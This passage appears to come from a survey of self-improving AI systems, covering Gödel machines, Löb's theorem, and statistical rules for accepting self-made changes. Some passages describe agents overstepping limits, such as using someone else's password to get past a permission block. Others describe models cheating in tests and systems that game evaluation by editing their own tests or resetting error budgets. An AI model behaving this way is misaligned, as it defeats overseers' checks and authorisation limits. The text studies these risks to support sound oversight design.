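How strictly a harness enforces a lesson probably matters more. The tests-only check ran as code, so the model could not ignore it, and every repair failed. A model can ignore written advice that doesn't suit the task, and a memory system can leave irrelevant notes out of the prompt. This fits the losses, which were mostly a few points in the experiments with business advice and far larger for the coding agents.

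The tasks also differed in how directly they conflicted. Writing tests for SWT-Bench ruled out the edits that a repair requires. By contrast, the scientific test tasks all required fitting a model to data, so a habit learned in one science could at worst produce a poor model in another.

Finally, the order of learning differed. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, every pass included both kinds of task, so the method could detect and undo damage to either. Zhao and colleagues' agents never went back to the first type of task, so nothing in the process would have revealed the damage. The same method, AHE, ended with a net gain on its old tasks in one study and lost all its repair ability in the other. The two-weight network also keeps both skills if it trains on a mixture and loses the first if it trains on one task after the other. A direct test would run AHE on the same tasks twice, once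 mixed and once in sequence.

Whether a change improves performance can also depend on the model. Zheng and colleagues found that a harness evolved with a DeepSeek model raised a GLM model's score on unseen tasks by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6 points.

### When capability and conduct move apart

An update can also raise a system's task scores while making its conduct worse. Suppose an agent has to update a database but lacks permission to change one of the tables. A test that counts only finished work will fail the agent if it stops to ask, but pass it if it finds somebody else's password and carries on. A team that selects changes by such a test will tend to adopt versions that break the rules. METR had a related problem estimating the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated in some test runs.

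In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It did so because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests. OpenAI appears to have treated good conduct as a minimum requirement that greater ability could not offset, which is also how a rule based on the lowest score works.

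Restricting what an agent may do can also lower its task scores. The workflow that cut the coding agent's success on repairs from 96 to 66 per cent included a block on network commands. A company that does not want its agent to contact outside systems might consider that block an improvement even if it lowers performance somewhat.

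## Accepting a change by proof

Tests can miss a loss in a domain nobody thought to check. A proof that a candidate is better would cover every situation its assumptions allow. It could also replace tests that are impossible to run. For example, measuring how much reward a robot would earn by following a plan for its whole life would use up that life. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

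### How a Gödel machine works

The design starts with a utility function, a formula for what the machine should achieve. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here s is the state of the machine, including its program, and Env is the state of its environment. The present time step is t, the last is T, and r(t) is the reward at step t. E is the expected value, given s and Env. A machine that spends longer on a task has less time left to earn rewards, so this formula, unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, can reflect a gain like candidate B's, which halves the time per task.

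The initial program has two parts. One deals with the environment by any existing method, however poor. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the machine's own future. It starts from axioms, statements that it takes as true, which describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the rewards and costs, such as which inputs count as a reward and how much time an action takes;
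- the environment, meaning the ways in which it might respond and any known probabilities;
- the initial program, including the proof searcher itself;
- the utility function;
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability.

A program can contain a complete description of itself without an infinite regress, just as some programs can print their own source code.

The searcher tries short programs that write proofs, because going through all possible proofs in order of length would take time that grows exponentially with proof length. In each round it doubles the total time available and divides it among these programs according to preset probabilities that favour shorter programs. The programs can extend a proof only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something observed in the machine's memory, so they cannot produce an invalid proof.

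The searcher is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. It compares two choices at a stated time:

u(switch to the new program) > u(carry on with the present one)

Once the machine has such a proof, it checks that the stated time has not passed, then runs the new program, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher. The proof does not have to include a calculation of either utility. For instance, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of part of the searcher will save far more time than the rewrite takes.

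### What the optimality theorem guarantees

If the machine keeps its present program, it also keeps searching for better rewrites. Suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's expected reward from 100 to 105 but delete the searcher, which would otherwise find a rewrite worth 120 an hour later. Keeping the present program is then worth 120, which is more than 105, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false.

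Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this example. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine adopts has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine's proof must also account for all the later changes the rewrite would make possible, so the machine needs no separate proof that it is getting better at improving itself.

A rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to the utility function, the axioms, the hardware and the initial proof searcher, so it need not be the best program possible. If the searcher is too slow to find a much better program in the machine's lifetime, a mediocre rewrite can be globally optimal. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

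Consistent axioms can also be false. If one states that customers never send sentences longer than 20 words, the machine might correctly deduce that a new translation program is better, but the program might still fail on real contracts.

### Where the weights go

A Gödel machine still needs a way to compare candidate D with incumbent A, and its utility function must already supply one. Suppose that the reward for each task equals the system's score in that domain, and ignore any later changes. If coding, mathematics and translation tasks are equally common, D earns an average of 71.3 and A earns 70, so the machine could correctly prove that D is better. If 60 per cent of the tasks are translations and the rest are split equally between coding and mathematics, D earns 62.8 and A earns 66, so the machine could correctly prove that A is better.

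The weight of each kind of task depends on how often it is likely to arrive, which the environment axioms determine, and how much a point in it is worth, which the reward axioms determine. Schmidhuber also allows utility functions based on the worst case instead of the average.

A mistake in the utility function is hard for the machine to correct. It can change the function, but only if the change scores better under the old one. If the function leaves out translation, adding it will normally not count as an improvement. If the function rewards only finished work, a version that breaks the rules could provably score higher.

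### Improvements that nobody can prove

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that for any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a program could list, some true statements have no proof from those axioms. Gödel constructed a sentence equivalent to "these axioms do not prove this sentence". If the axioms proved it, they would also prove that such a proof exists, which contradicts the sentence. Consistent axioms therefore cannot prove the sentence, so it is true.

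A self-modifying program can face the same difficulty. Suppose a rewrite removes a safeguard that matters only if a certain unbounded search succeeds. If the search will never succeed but the axioms do not prove this, removing the safeguard is an improvement that a Gödel machine will never adopt.

Schmidhuber replies that results about infinitely many cases matter less to a machine with a limited life. If the safeguard matters only when the search succeeds within 100 years, a computer could answer the question, though it might take 100 years. He also argues that if no proof exists, people cannot do much better. This is less convincing, because people often adopt a change after testing it, without any proof.

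A Gödel machine could use test results too, by treating them as observations and proving that they make a change worthwhile on average. But that conclusion would depend on the probabilities in the machine's axioms. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that these probabilities are arbitrary, so proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

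### Trusting a successor with the same axioms

Most useful rewrites would leave the machine's method of accepting changes unchanged. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that proof can fail even for these rewrites. In the paper's model, an agent departs from its default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. Suppose the agent considers creating a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms, T. The successor will depart from its default only when T proves that doing so is at least as good. To approve the successor by this reasoning, the agent has to show, using T, that whatever T proves about the successor's actions is true.

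Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 rules this out in all but trivial cases. For any statement φ,

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". If we add "φ is false" to T as an axiom, the larger set of axioms proves that T does not prove φ. The larger set is inconsistent only if T proves φ, so it has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

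Suppose the designers instead build T so that its own axioms state that everything T proves is true, including what it proves using those axioms. By Löb's theorem, T is then inconsistent and proves every statement, including that every action is at least as good as the default. Fallenstein and Soares give an informal version of the danger, called the procrastination paradox. An agent's only goal is to have a button pressed at some point. It reasons that if it waits, its identical successor will either press the button or prove that somebody will press it later, so waiting is safe. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. If T's axioms do not state that everything T proves is true, the agent cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button at once.

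Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine meets the same obstacle. The optimality theorem assumes consistent axioms, but the machine cannot prove that its own are consistent, so it cannot show that a successor with the same axioms will reason soundly. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than continuing to run its present program. It cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, in which case the present program could prove anything and might happen to adopt the best possible rewrite.

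Some rewrites seem to avoid this problem. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a long set-up phase in a world where the best plan is to keep pressing a lever. A rewrite that skips the set-up is better than any plan that delays the first press, so the proof doesn't need to cover how the machine will reason later.

Researchers have proposed several answers for the harder cases:

- Each version can use weaker axioms than the one before. Fallenstein and Soares describe a series in which T7 proves that T6 is trustworthy, T6 does the same for T5, and so on, but an agent that starts with T7 can rewrite itself only seven times.
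- An infinite series of axiom systems avoids that limit. Each system can trust the next for statements that a checkable property holds at every time step, such as "up to this step, the AI has not destroyed the world".
- The agent can use a different logic. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces truth with assertibility, roughly whether one has adequate grounds for a statement. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and proposes two that do not.
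- The agent can reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem does not apply.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, develop the probabilistic approach. They prove that certain agents would see no advantage in modifying themselves if only outward behaviour affects utility and their separate decisions already fit together well. They describe their results as sketches and call the second condition "bold and unjustifiable". Their theorems also concern whether an agent would want to stay as it is, whereas accepting a candidate requires recognising a better version. The probabilistic approach may not remove the procrastination paradox either, since Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system had almost the same problem.

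### Why nobody has built a full Gödel machine

Even when a proof exists, finding it may take far too long. Suppose the proof-writing programs use ten possible instructions, all equally likely, and the shortest program that works has 20 instructions. That program gets only one part in 10²⁰ of the search time, so if it needs 1,000 steps, the search will take about 10²³ steps, or 3 million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher has the best possible growth rate, but growth rates ignore constant factors such as this 10²⁰. He points out that the machine could rewrite its searcher to reduce these factors, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find a proof.

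The axioms are just as hard to supply. A proof that a new version translates better needs axioms that specify either what a good translation is or how customers would reward one. Nobody has such a definition, and predicting the rewards would require a mathematical model of the customers. If the system learns, its future weights depend on data it has not yet received, so the proof must hold for any data that the environment axioms allow. Demski and colleagues add that a realistic theory cannot assume an agent can predict its successor's decisions. If the agent could work them all out in advance, it would have little need for a more capable successor.

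Schmidhuber ended his paper on the Gödel machine by asking which theorems engineers should add as axioms to make the machine practical. No full version exists, and later systems that borrow the name use tests to decide which changes to accept.

### Being right and being certified right

A program may be correct on every input even though no one has enough evidence to guarantee it. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) studies this difference by asking when a learner can safely stop consulting its teacher. A tester faces the same question when deciding whether a candidate has passed enough tests.

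In one example, the learner has to find a rule that gives 0 or 1 for every whole number. The candidates are eight rules that each add up some of the number's last three binary digits and give 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. They differ only in which digits they add. Rule 1 adds the last two digits, and rule 2 uses only the third from the end.

| Number | Last three binary digits | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
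|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose rule 1 is correct and the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6. It might adopt rule 1 and be right about every number, but its evidence fits rule 2 equally well. The learner gained nothing by asking about 6, because under all eight rules the answers for 3 and 5 determine the answer for 6. If it had asked about 1 instead, the three answers would have eliminated every rule except rule 1 and so proved rule 1 correct for every whole number.

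The certificate depends on knowing that only three digits matter. If a fourth digit could matter, the answers for 1, 3 and 5 would not reveal it, because all three numbers have a 0 in that place.

Lu asks whether a program could supply this kind of knowledge by reading the rival programs' code and listing the inputs needed to tell them apart. No program can do this in every case, even when both rivals always finish. For any program P, we can write one rival that always answers 0 and another that answers 1 on input t if P finishes within t steps, and 0 otherwise. If P never finishes, the rivals always give the same answers. If P does finish, they differ on every large enough t, and a correct list must include at least one such input. Running the second rival on the listed inputs would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes, which no program can always determine.

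The result rules out a universal method, but particular cases can still be easy, as the three-digit example shows. If two programs are guaranteed to differ, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find an input on which they differ. Lu also stresses that the result does not limit practical improvement. A program could keep storing answers and getting faster forever, whether or not anyone can certify its replacements.

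Lu's experiments show that a full certificate can be hard to obtain when the useful inputs are rare. In one set of 600 simulated tasks, 99 per cent of the inputs came from a restricted group. A learner that stopped once a statistical test put its error rate at 2 per cent or less did so in 90.67 per cent of the runs. Its error rate in those runs averaged 0.335 per cent and never exceeded the limit. A learner that waited until the inputs it happened to get certified every answer stopped in only 4.83 per cent of the runs. When Lu supplied a list of the right questions in advance, the learner obtained a full certificate in every run, with no more than 16 questions.

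## Accepting a change by testing

Most self-modifying systems adopt a change because the new version did well on a test, without the kind of proof a Gödel machine requires. Test results can be wrong, and the risk of accepting a wrong one grows as a system tests more changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with benchmark results. They started with one simple coding agent, built around a language model whose weights never changed. It had a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then went as follows:

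- The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favoured agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent had some chance.
- The parent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its own code.
- The system tested the new agent and added it to the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

To save money, the system first tested each new agent on 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Agents that passed got another 50 tasks, and only the most promising were tested on 200.

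After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned, for instance, to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Making several attempts uses more computation per task, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

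The archive kept agents that scored worse than their parents, including two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have rejected both, and the search would not have reached the best agent by that path. But a user wants a single agent, and the one with the highest of many noisy scores usually owes part of its score to luck. The score rose by 24 points, from 14 to 38 per cent, on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but by 16.5 points on the full benchmark.

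Luck cannot explain most of the improvement. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although it had never seen those tasks. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same harness raised the SWE-bench score from 19 to 59.5 per cent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, scoring 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

The experiment covered only coding. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

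### How greedy acceptance goes wrong

Many systems use a simpler rule, called greedy acceptance: the candidate replaces the incumbent whenever it scores higher on a fixed set of tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what happens when no candidate is really better or worse than the incumbent and the scores differ only by chance. The first candidate has a one in two chance of beating the incumbent's score. The next has a one in three chance of setting a new record, then one in four, and so on. With N candidates, the expected number of acceptances is

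1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

This gives 2.9 false acceptances from 25 candidates, 4.2 from 99 and 6.5 from 1,000.

The reported score also rises, because the best of 100 such scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. On a test of 100 tasks with a true success rate of 50 per cent, the standard deviation is 5 points, so a system that had not improved would appear to have gone from 50 to about 62.5 per cent.

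The calculation assumes that the errors in different versions' scores are independent. Versions of one agent that take the same test tend to be lucky on the same tasks, which makes false acceptances rarer. Scoring the incumbent again in every round makes false acceptances more common, because candidates no longer have to beat its earlier lucky score. An equally able candidate then wins nearly half the time, and a slightly worse one almost as often.

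### PACE: a bet on each change

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes adopting a candidate only when its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same tasks, and the test counts only those that exactly one of them solves. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it should solve at most half of these.

The tester starts with an imaginary £1 and bets a fixed share, λ, of their current wealth on the candidate each time the two versions disagree. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. The tester adopts the candidate when the wealth reaches £1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false acceptance.

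ZayxShawn normally sets λ at 0.5 and α at 0.05. Each win then multiplies the wealth by 1.5, each loss halves it, and the target is £20. Seven straight wins bring the wealth to £17.09, and an eighth takes it past the target to £25.63. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins.

If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the expected wealth never rises above £1. The chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at £20 would have more than £1 on average. This limit holds however often the tester looks at the results, so the tester can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But with an ordinary significance test, someone who checks after every task and stops at the first significant result will falsely accept a candidate more than 5 per cent of the time.

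ZayxShawn compared PACE with greedy acceptance on small Qwen2.5 models that improved by editing their own prompts. Each run used 40 school-level mathematics problems to decide which edits to accept and another 120 to check those decisions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so each run offered one large, real improvement. Greedy acceptance adopted three or more changes per run on average, of which 30 to 42 per cent brought no gain on the 120 problems. PACE adopted the real improvement and no other change in every run, and it used about 18 per cent fewer evaluations.

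PACE and greedy acceptance led to the same final accuracy with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. With a model of 3 billion, PACE gained 74 points on average and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that this difference could be due to chance.

In another experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance adopted between 13 and 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 per cent of them were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE adopted less than one change per run, and accuracy stayed about the same.

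A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so comparing the versions on the same tasks and requiring strong evidence probably mattered more than the betting. The betting test can also miss real improvements. Candidate E, which solved every task the incumbent did and two more, would bring the wealth to only £2.25. In one pass through 40 tasks, PACE can adopt a candidate only if it is at least eight tasks ahead, a lead of 20 points. When ZayxShawn weakened the harmful instruction so that removing it added 18 points, PACE gained an average of 14 and greedy acceptance gained all 18.

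Running more tasks does not always help PACE detect an improvement, because at λ = 0.5 the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63 per cent of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60 per cent is an improvement, but PACE would usually reject it unless the tester made smaller bets.

The evidence comes only from prompt edits with one family of small models. The guarantee applies to each change separately, so an agent that tests 100 worthless changes, each with a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, will adopt five of them on average.

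### A limit for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead limit the chance of making even one false acceptance in a whole run. They call this limit δ and divide it among the tests. One of their schedules gives test number k a significance level of

α(k) = δ / [k(k + 1)]

If δ is 5 per cent, the level is 2.5 per cent for the first test, 0.83 per cent for the second and 0.045 per cent for the tenth. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the levels add up to no more than δ, however many tests are run. The chance of at least one false acceptance cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each test, so it stays within δ.

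The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The tester fixes the candidate, the scoring rule and the significance level before seeing any results from the test.
- Each test uses newly drawn tasks. Results that helped to suggest or select the change do not count.
- Every test uses up its share of δ, including those that fail or break off early.
- The system installs exactly the version that passed.
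- The goal and the mix of tasks stay the same throughout the run.

Under these conditions, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every accepted change raises average performance on the declared tasks. The system might still find no improvements, since a rule that rejects every change also meets this guarantee.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that calculates areas under curves and can change how finely it divides each curve. The test used only 36 curves, so they could work out the true success rate of every version. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each.

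| Acceptance rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on 8 sampled tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate test of each change at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The Statistical Gödel Machine finished less than 2 points ahead of the eight-task rule but needed almost nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change separately did as well as the Statistical Gödel Machine with fewer comparisons. When the researchers required more accurate answers, the eight-task rule made no false acceptances and reached the same final score as the other methods.

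In simulations with weaker effects, 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of runs had a false acceptance under the limit on the whole run, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent when each change had its own 5 per cent test. But the stricter rule also rejected more real improvements and ended with lower performance. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, which do much less damage than harmful changes. The stricter rule is easier to justify when a single bad change could do serious damage.

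The researchers also tried the method on a real image-classifying neural network. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, won 3,941 of 25,000 paired comparisons and lost 954, so the system adopted it. The next candidate had looked 0.4 points better in development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system kept the incumbent. These two decisions show that the procedure can run, but they are too few to measure its error rate.

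### How many tasks a test needs

Wu and colleagues give a number of paired tasks that is enough to detect a real gain of μ:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here β is the chance of missing the gain. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.2 (80 per cent power), the two square roots are 1.73 and 1.27. They add up to 3, so the formula becomes n > 18/μ². Detecting a gain of 10 points takes about 1,800 paired tasks, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 45,000. By the tenth test of a run, where the significance level is 0.045 per cent, these numbers rise to about 3,300 and 82,000.

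Other tests may need far fewer tasks, because the formula allows for two versions that disagree on nearly every task, whereas successive versions of one program often agree on most of them. If they disagree on 20 per cent, a standard approximation for paired tests gives about 120 tasks for a 10-point gain and 3,100 for a 2-point gain. Even 3,100 tasks is about six times the size of SWE-bench Verified, so most agents that adopt such small gains one at a time are relying partly on chance.

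### Many domains at once

A team that wants to avoid regressions has to test every domain, and more tests produce more false alarms. Suppose a candidate performs exactly like the incumbent in 20 domains, and a tester reports a regression wherever the candidate's loss is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false regression is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

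A team that rejected every candidate with an apparent regression would therefore discard almost two thirds of harmless changes. Lowering the significance level to 0.25 per cent in each domain would reduce the chance of a false alarm to just under 5 per cent, but the tests would miss more real regressions.

A test that finds no significant loss may have missed a real one. With 40 tasks in a domain, a candidate could easily become several points worse without a significant result. A non-inferiority test requires stronger evidence. The tester sets a margin, the largest loss that users would tolerate, and accepts the candidate only if the results make a larger loss unlikely.

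If a candidate has to pass such a test in all 20 domains, the tester does not need to lower the significance level. A candidate that is unacceptably worse in any one domain has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that domain's test, and therefore of passing all 20. But harmless candidates will often fail. If one has an 80 per cent chance of passing in each domain, its chance of passing in all 20 is only about 1 per cent. To raise that to 80 per cent, it would need a 99 per cent chance in each, which takes many more tasks per domain.

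### How tolerated losses add up

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration had suggested letting manufacturers update approved diagnostic software under a procedure agreed in advance. In the paper's scheme, an update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and worse by no more than the margin on any other. For diagnostic software, the measures are usually sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears.

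Small losses can add up even when every update meets this condition. In one simulation with a margin of 5 points, each update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the two switching each time. Every two updates therefore lowered both by 1.25 points. If a regulator approved 20 such updates, sensitivity and specificity would each fall by 12.5 points. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last.

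Bio-creep occurred consistently when the rule compared each candidate only with the latest approved version. Comparing it only with the original version doesn't solve the problem, because a system that has improved a lot can then lose nearly all of its gains and still pass. Feng and colleagues avoided the decline by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. If the tests make no errors, no measure can then fall more than one margin below its best value so far.

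That protection made approvals slower. When proposed versions sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, the rule that looked only at the latest version had the highest average performance, because its tests were less strict. Also, if a fixed limit on errors has to cover all future tests, each new test is allowed fewer errors, until almost no version can pass. Feng and colleagues therefore counted errors only over a recent period, 15 time steps in their simulations. One of their rules also allowed more errors whenever a version proved clearly better than an earlier benchmark.

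*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these guarantees no longer hold if the data change over time. A hospital that starts treating older patients, or a translation bureau that takes on a new kind of client, would need new test cases before it could rely on the old comparisons.

### Weighing repairs against damage

Agents often propose changes after studying their own failures, so their candidates tend to do better on tasks the incumbent failed and may do worse on the rest. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove that such a candidate is better on average if

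L > (1 − Z) · D

Z is the share of tasks the incumbent fails. L is how much the candidate's gain on those tasks adds to the overall average. D is the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks the incumbent already solves.

Candidates E and F both satisfy the inequality. The incumbent fails 20 of 100 tasks, so Z is 0.2. F solves all 20, which makes L 0.20, but fails 18 of the 80 that the incumbent solved, which makes D 0.225. The right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.18. L exceeds this by 0.02, so F improves the average by at least 2 points, and its actual improvement is exactly 2 points. For E, L is 0.02 and D is 0, so the right-hand side is 0.

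The inequality protects the average but not the individual tasks, so Cai and colleagues also cap D. Their rule accepts a candidate if its measured gain on failed tasks is large enough, its measured change on the other tasks is below the cap, and the inequality still holds after an allowance for measurement error. With a cap of 5 per cent, E could pass given enough test data, but F could not.

The cap also limits how good the system can become, because the rule counts the whole permitted change as a possible loss. If the incumbent solves 96 per cent of its tasks, a perfect candidate would gain 4 points, but the rule would deduct 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points for possible losses and reject it. Cai and colleagues show that a rule based on each candidate's own measured losses can allow improvement beyond this limit. Smaller gains still take more testing to confirm, so progress may stop because the testing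 required is impractical, even if better versions exist.

### Using the same test again

New test tasks are expensive, so most systems reuse the old ones. An agent that sees its scores can learn which kinds of change suit those tasks and build on them. After many rounds, its candidates may fit the test set much better than they fit the work its users need. Correcting for the number of tests does not fully solve this problem, because the usual corrections assume that nobody used the test data to help choose the candidates.

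Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite studies of ImageNet and of Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, which found that reusing test sets led to less overfitting than worst-case calculations predict. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest that this is because successful methods can usually be described briefly, and a short description can hold little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

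Researchers tested this with AI agents that do machine-learning research. One agent searched for a good model using a validation set. A fresh agent then tried to match the result with only the training data and a very short prompt. When the researchers deliberately made the first agent overfit, the second could not reproduce its result. In another version, the first agent learned only whether each model beat the best so far.

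Such limited feedback helps because twenty yes-or-no answers can lead an agent to at most 2²⁰, or about a million, different final systems. With 10,000 test tasks, a standard bound gives at least a 95 per cent chance that none of these systems will score more than 2.9 percentage points above its true level. Exact scores for every task could lead the agent to far more systems, which would make the bound much weaker.

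Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, use the same idea to give a guarantee for a whole run on one reused test set. Their method, REUSE, tells the part of the system that proposes changes only which candidate won, if any. It then divides the permitted error among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. If there are K candidates in each round and p of the earlier rounds ended in an acceptance, the number of possible histories before round t is

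C(t − 1, p) · K^p

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p rounds those were. For example, with two candidates per round and one acceptance so far, four histories could lead to round 3. Each history fixes the next candidates without any further information from the test set, so an ordinary paired test is valid for each one.

Sun and colleagues compared acceptance rules on a program that learns to predict types of forest cover. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran every rule 30 times and checked the accepted changes on 50,000 examples that no rule had used. With a reused test set of 2,000 examples, they found:

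| Acceptance rule | Final gain in accuracy | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 |
| Based on the Darwin Gödel Machine | 3.89 points | 6.4 | 34 |
| Based on PACE | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5% divided equally among all tests | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 |

In this experiment, the greedy rule accepted many unnecessary changes, but they did little lasting harm. About 19 per cent of its acceptances were false, yet its final gain was as large as REUSE's. The reused test set overstated the greedy rule's final gain by only 0.43 points.

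REUSE did much better than an equal division of the 5 per cent, perhaps because it reserves more of the permitted error for early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. With 10,000 test examples, the difference nearly disappeared. The equal division gained 6.90 points and REUSE 7.19, both without a false acceptance. The rule based on PACE, which used a fixed number of tasks instead of bets, gained 7.23 points but made three false acceptances. REUSE is therefore most useful when test data are scarce. The researchers have tried it on only one task, and on software much simpler than a general-purpose agent.

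### Why the system must not control its evaluator

All these methods assume that a worthless candidate has only a small chance of passing. If the system can edit its own tests, that chance may rise to 100 per cent. An agent that deletes the tests it fails will get a perfect score, regardless of its ability. A search that keeps whatever scores highest will keep such an edit if one turns up, even if the agent never intended to cheat.

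Wu and colleagues therefore keep four things outside the system's control: the scoring program, access to the test data, the decision rule, and the record of how much of δ remains. The record is easy to overlook, but if the system could reset it, each new series of tests would begin at the generous level of 2.5 per cent, and the limit on the whole run would no longer hold.

The evaluator may also need to change, for example when somebody finds a faulty test. Someone outside the self-modification loop should approve that change. The tester then has to score the current version and the candidate again, because results from the old and new evaluators are not comparable.

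Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a coding agent with this separation. The agent writes its own tests to guide its search, and a separate grader measures the result without influencing the search. The design also includes a statistical check on changes to the harness, based on Wu and colleagues' method, but Sengupta left it out of the live coding experiments because it took too long. The reported gains with two models, from 24 to 28 and from 29 to 34 of 52 tasks, therefore do not show whether the check works, and they come from single runs. Sengupta adds that nobody has proved that the guarantees still hold when an agent produces the data used to judge it.

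An evaluator that the system cannot alter can still be biased. Suppose a language model judges the answers and gives longer ones higher scores. Repeated selection will make the answers longer, and the scores will rise even if the answers are no better. Testing on new tasks will not reveal the problem if the final judge has the same bias. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that the error in the final result depends on how much of the bias the development and final judges share. If the bias has added 6 points to the development score and the final judge shares half of it, the final test will overstate the improvement by 3 points. Testers can avoid this for code by running the program and checking what it does. For translation, they may need several human experts and a measure of how often they agree.

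## Whether the improvement process itself gets better

An acceptance rule can show that a candidate is better than the incumbent, but it shows little about the improver that produced the candidate. For example, an improver that never changes could find one good change in each of ten rounds, and the software would get better every round without the improver getting any better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish product claims, which are about the final system, from process claims, which are about how the system improves. A claim of recursive self-improvement is a process claim, so a higher final score cannot establish it.

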